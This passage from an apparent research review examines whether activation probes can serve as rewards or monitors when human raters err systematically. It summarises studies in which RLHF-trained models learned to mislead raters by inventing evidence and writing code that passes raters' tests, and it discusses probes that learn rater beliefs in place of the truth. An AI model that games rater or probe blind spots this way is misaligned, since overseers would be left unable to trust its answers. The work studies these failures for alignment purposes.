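These results are encouraging for probes that read a frozen model, but they don't settle whether probes stay accurate when they read the model being trained. The reward probes read the starting model during all 360 updates, so any change in the policy's own activations was a side effect of learning to write different text. The test therefore measured how much this ordinary drift had affected the probes, and found little effect.

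With a live reader, changes in the activations can also earn reward. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, which used backpropagation, reports that harmful answers were moving towards the safe side of a fixed probe's boundary within the first five updates. A policy gradient with a live reader should fall between this case and a frozen copy. Testing this would require running the old probe on both sets of activations at regular intervals and comparing the results with a run that leaves the probe out of the reward.

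## Does an internal readout do better than raters who are systematically wrong?

Readouts are tested against labels, so the tests can't detect a mistake that a readout shares with the people who supplied the labels. Supporters of readouts hope that the model's activations sometimes contain the right answer when the raters are wrong. Whether a probe trained on the raters' labels could find that answer depends partly on the kind of errors the raters make.

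### Random and systematic errors

Suppose each rater misjudges 20% of answers at random, independently of the others. A majority vote among five raters is wrong about 6% of the time, and a vote among fifteen about 0.4%. Even a probe trained on one rating per answer can become more accurate than its labels, because raters call true answers true 80% of the time and false answers true 20% of the time. The scores that best fit the labels are therefore higher for true answers.

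Systematic errors depend on something in the answer. Suppose every rater tends to accept a false claim if it comes with a precise statistic. Fifteen raters then make the same mistake as one, and more labels only strengthen the probe's association between statistics and truth. A policy trained on the probe's score will learn to include statistics, even if it has to invent them.

### Models that learned to convince raters

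*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that ordinary preference training, here reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can teach a model to exploit errors of this kind. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a coding model of the same size wrote programs, and raters had ten minutes to judge each one and could write and run their own tests.

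For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so to imitate them, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset.

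| Task and reward | Rater error rate, before → after training | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judgements of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved the trained models' answers 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more accurate. In one case the raters did worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase isn't due to a change in which questions it got wrong.

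The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained coding model wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the raters' own tests, which the model had never seen. In one example, its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program was clearer and passed 58.3% of the full set, but it failed a rater's first test.

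When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general. The models were small and the raters were short of time, so the size of the effect may not carry over to stronger models or more careful raters.

Mistaken labels can also do harm without reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning a language model on mistaken human labels can leave it performing worse than its base model, according to 2025 work by Wang and others that Canavan and colleagues cite.

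### What the activations may add

A readout could help if the model represents the truth in cases that raters misjudge. Models can outperform people on some judgements, as they did at guessing an author's gender in the tests of Internal Coherence Maximization.

Activations can also contain information that a model's answers don't show. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) tested a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on recognising rhetorical parallelism, using a ranking measure where 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.18 when prompted, while a probe on its activations scored 0.93. But on analogies between stories, the probe and the prompted open models all scored about 0.35, so the activations don't always contain more than the answers do.

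*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley et al., 2023) points out that a readout can be useful without being more accurate than the raters, as long as it makes different mistakes. Suppose raters and a probe are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. They agree on 68% of yes-or-no cases, and when they agree they are right 94% of the time. An expert can then examine the 32% where they disagree. If the probe has instead learned to reproduce the raters' errors, the two agree on every case and are still right only 80% of the time.

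Wen and colleagues tried a probe on their own trained models, which had learned to convince raters. They adapted a method that other researchers had used to detect flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. The original method was almost perfect (an AUC of 0.993), but the adapted one did little better than guessing. The models may not have represented their wrong answers as wrong, which would leave a probe nothing to find. Or the probe may have measured the wrong thing, since the original method built its detector from "yes" and "no" answers to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

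### Two readers that fit the same labels

Even if a model's activations contain the truth, a readout trained on raters' labels may learn something else. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrate this with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve plans whose predicted video looks good. If a plan would end with a thief swapping the diamond for a convincing fake, the video would look fine, but the system has to represent the swap to predict that video correctly.

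The trainer therefore adds a reader that uses the system's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People watch the videos and supply the labels. Training could produce a "direct translator", which reports the contents of the system's world model, or a "human simulator", which predicts what a person watching the video would believe. The human simulator would report that the diamond was safe.

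The same problem arises with a probe for true answers. Suppose raters judge 800 of 1,000 answers correctly, and the other 200 are false claims, supported by invented statistics, that they mark as true. A probe that reads truth assigns a probability of 0.9 to each answer's correct label, while a probe that reads rater beliefs assigns 0.9 to the label the raters would give.

If the trainer uses only the 800 correct labels, both readers have an average loss of −log 0.9, or 0.105. They disagree about all of the other 200 answers, but nothing in the training data favours one over the other. If the trainer uses all 1,000 labels, the rater-belief reader still has a loss of 0.105, while the truth reader's loss rises to

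0.8 × 0.105 + 0.2 × 2.303 = 0.54.

The truth reader now looks much worse because its outputs differ from the labels wherever the raters are wrong. On a held-out test labeled by the same raters, its accuracy would also be 80% and the rater-belief reader's 100%. If the trainer then used the rater-belief reader as a reward, a convincing false claim would score as high as a true one, much as in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

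A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of activations, so it can't simulate a person. It can predict what raters would believe only if the network already represents those beliefs or something closely related to them. This is plausible, because language models learn from human text. For instance, some of the unsupervised probes of Farquhar and colleagues predicted the opinions of a character named Alice instead of the right answers.

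### Trying to rule out the wrong reader

Better labels help up to a point. Suppose experts with plenty of time correct the labels on ten of the 200 answers, and the trainer adds those ten to the 800. The truth reader's loss stays at 0.105 and the rater-belief reader's rises to 0.13, so training now favours the truth reader.

But a reader that simulates the experts would fit these labels too. Christiano and colleagues consider having a person secretly tamper with the camera and then label the result, so that the label is right even though other people watching would be fooled. If people could think of 100 ways to tamper, a reader could fit those labels by simulating an observer who checks for all 100, but it would still miss a method that relies on physics no human understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but the system being read might learn faster than people could, even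 with that help.

A trainer could instead penalise readers that are complicated or slow, in the hope that translating is simpler than simulating a person. This may fail if the system describes the world in very fine detail, because finding a diamond in that description could take more computation than working out what an observer would believe.

The trainer could also look for odd patterns in the reader's answers. Suppose a harmless-looking action leads to camera tampering 49% of the time, and the system predicts this but people don't. After this action, the diamond looks safe in about half of the predicted videos. A human simulator must attribute each of these videos to real safety or to tampering, with no basis for favouring either. It therefore reports each about 25% of the time, but both together only 0.5% of the time, rather than the roughly 6% expected if the two were unrelated. A direct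 translator would report tampering 49% of the time and real safety 1% of the time, with no such conflict between them. The trainer could penalise a reader whose answers conflict in this way, though Christiano and colleagues describe how a dishonest reader might learn to adjust its answers to avoid the penalty.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up, considers rewarding readers whose answers vary more with the system's internal state, since a human simulator would give the same answer whenever the video looked the same. The counterexample is a reader that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers vary more but are no more truthful.

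These arguments are about the worst case, since Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe any plausible situation in which it fails, however unlikely. They write that it isn't obvious which reader the training would find, which is partly a question for experiments.

### Probes on models with trained errors

Mallen and colleagues built models that give right answers to some prompts and systematically wrong answers to others. They fine-tuned eight language models, ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a particular mistake when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, the mistake was to add one to the first digit of the sum, so a model given a "Bob" prompt would accept "34 + 25 = 69" and reject "34 + 25 = 59".

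The researchers fitted probes to activations from Alice's prompts, using correct labels, and tested them on Bob's prompts. On Alice's prompts, the right answer was also the answer the model was about to give, so a probe could have learned to detect either one. The two differed on Bob's prompts, so the test showed which one the probe had learned.

Probes in the middle layers usually followed the truth. Mallen and colleagues measured success as the share of a gap that the probe recovered:

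share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The ceiling is the AUC of a probe trained on correct labels with Alice, and the floor is the AUC of a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels with Bob. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder test, the probes were trained only on easy questions with Alice and then tested on hard questions with Bob. The best probe reached an AUC of 0.79, which recovered 75% of the gap between the floor of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.87.

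Probes in later layers sometimes followed the model's wrong answers instead of the correct ones. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer where, on data like its training set, the probe did nearly as well as at its best layer. This rule doesn't require examples of the model's errors.

The result is encouraging for a trainer who can collect correct labels in some situations and wants a probe that stays accurate in others. It doesn't show that a probe can recover the truth from wrong labels, since the successful probes were trained on correct ones. When the researchers trained probes on Bob's wrong labels and tested them with Alice, the probes didn't switch to following the model's correct answers.

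The set-up may also have made the truth unusually easy to find. Fine-tuning had taught each model the correct answers to the same kind of question, so the truth was probably prominent in its activations. The probe also had to distinguish the truth from the model's own output, whereas in Christiano and colleagues' problem it must distinguish the truth from what a person would believe, which may be harder.

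A related method might at least detect that something has changed. Mallen and colleagues recorded the probe scores at every layer for Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual the pattern of scores was on other questions. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of up to 0.95, without any examples of Bob's errors. The method can flag an answer as suspicious but can't identify the right one.

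### Weak supervisors and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested training on systematically wrong labels in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They were concerned that people may one day have to supervise models much more capable than themselves. To imitate this situation, they had small models label data and trained larger models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on those labels.

They also measured what share of a gap the student recovered, in this case the gap between the small model's accuracy and that of the large model trained on true labels. If those accuracies are 60% and 80%, a student that scores 70% has recovered half the gap, and one that exactly copied its supervisor, the small model, would recover none of it.

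On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was roughly as capable as GPT-2, a much older model. So the students didn't simply reproduce their labels, which included all of the supervisor's mistakes. Enough training on enough labels should in principle produce a perfect copy of the supervisor, but the amount of data was limited, and Burns and colleagues suggest that a small model's mistakes are hard for a larger one to imitate. Larger students copied fewer of the mistakes than smaller ones did.

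The students did copy some of their supervisors' errors. A student with perfect accuracy would agree with its supervisor only as often as the supervisor was right, but actual students often agreed more than that. When the gap in ability between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had finished one pass through the data. Stopping training at the peak would have helped, but finding the peak requires true labels.

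Adding a loss term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels, raised typical recovery on language tasks to nearly 80%. The term did less well in some settings, such as when the two models were close in ability. Like confidence rewards, it also depends on the student's predictions being mostly right.

Predicting human preferences was the hardest task. On the data that OpenAI used for ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. This task is the closest to ordinary preference training, so the strong results on other tasks may be a poor guide to that training.

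Most of these experiments retrained the whole student, but a smaller one used probes on frozen image networks. AlexNet, an older network that was 56.6% accurate, labelled 40,000 photographs. A linear probe trained on those labels, using a better network's activations, was 64.2% accurate. The same kind of probe was 74.9% accurate when trained on true labels, so the probe trained on AlexNet's labels closed 41.5% of the gap between AlexNet and the probe trained on true labels. This is direct evidence that a probe can be more accurate than a labeller whose errors are not random.

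Models may copy people's errors more easily than AlexNet's. Burns and colleagues expect future models to have prominent representations of human behaviour because they learn from so much of it, whereas the student models in their experiments probably had no existing representation of a small model's mistakes. They also note that GPT-4's training text already contained human-level answers to many of these tasks, which may have made the right answers easier to bring out.

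Later theoretical work supports some of this picture. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's error that depend mainly on the supervisor's quality and the training objective, and it warns against training too long on weak labels. In one setting, under certain assumptions, it proves that the student beats its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree, so a student that copies its supervisor perfectly has no guaranteed advantage.

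### From easy cases to hard ones

A trainer who can't trust raters on hard cases could collect labels only for easy cases, where raters are reliable, and hope the probe also works on the hard ones. This is the first method Christiano and colleagues consider. In the example above, it means using only the 800 correct labels.

Recent tests have given mixed results. Canavan and colleagues detected malicious computer commands with a probe trained only on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger. Its AUC was 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which is surprisingly high for such different tasks, but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter version. Another method reached 0.75 on the smaller model with a balanced training set, so that model's activations contained information that the number probe missed.

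The number probe was also among the methods that tracked political leaning instead of factual correctness. All of its training labels were correct, so removing the raters' mistakes from the training data doesn't guarantee a probe that tracks factual correctness.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that truth probes transferred well among simple factual statements but poorly to harder ones, whatever the wording of the prompt. A probe trained on one of the harder tasks, which used lists of two cities, had an AUC of about 1.0, so the model did represent the answer and the probes trained on simple statements had missed it. On a more difficult task, even a probe trained on that task reached only about 0.8. The model may not have worked out the answer reliably there, and better labels for easy cases wouldn't help.

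A probe trained on one kind of lie can rank other statements backwards. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on what they call expectation-inverted lying and tested it on ordinary true and false statements. Its AUC was about 0.28, so it tended to rank false statements above true ones. It may have learned something like what a listener expects to hear. A trainer with true labels would easily notice such a low AUC, but one without them might use the probe as a reward and train the model to say false things.

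### When there may be no fact for raters to get wrong

All of these experiments measure the raters against a right answer, but for a concept such as fairness or flourishing, there may be no agreed answer. Suppose a school allocates its places by lottery. Some raters call this fair because every child has the same chance, and others call it unfair because it ignores how hard the children have worked. If a probe's output matches one group's judgment, nobody can show that the probe is right and the other group is wrong.

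Raters can still make mistakes about values in a narrower sense. They may believe the lottery was honest when someone had rigged it, or judge the same case differently when the children's names change, even though they think names shouldn't matter. They would accept these as errors if someone pointed them out. A readout might avoid some of them, particularly the factual ones, but it could also repeat them. The model learned its concept of fairness from human text, and if the writers favoured certain names, its concept may have the same bias.

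This also affects how to interpret Burns and colleagues' results. Their language tasks included questions about ethics, such as whether a statement was just, and their reward-modelling task used human preferences. The "true" labels for these tasks were other people's judgements, so recovering the gap meant agreeing with those people, whereas in arithmetic it would have meant getting the sum right.

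Probes may also fail to show that a question has no settled answer, as happened when Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics with political claims. For comparison, they trained a probe on labeled data, with a target of 0.5 for every political claim. This teaches the probe to be neutral, but someone must first decide which claims are matters of opinion.

Christiano and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by limiting their problem to clear questions about the world, such as whether the diamond is in the room. They argue that honest answers to even the narrowest questions might be enough to define an acceptable goal for a very powerful AI. Such a readout would report facts, such as whether a patient is in pain or whether a lottery was rigged, and people would judge what mattered. In Byrnes's plan, the AI's own concept of flourishing would have to supply that judgement too. If two networks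 gave different judgements, as Christian and colleagues' reward models did, more accurate labels about the world wouldn't show which was right.
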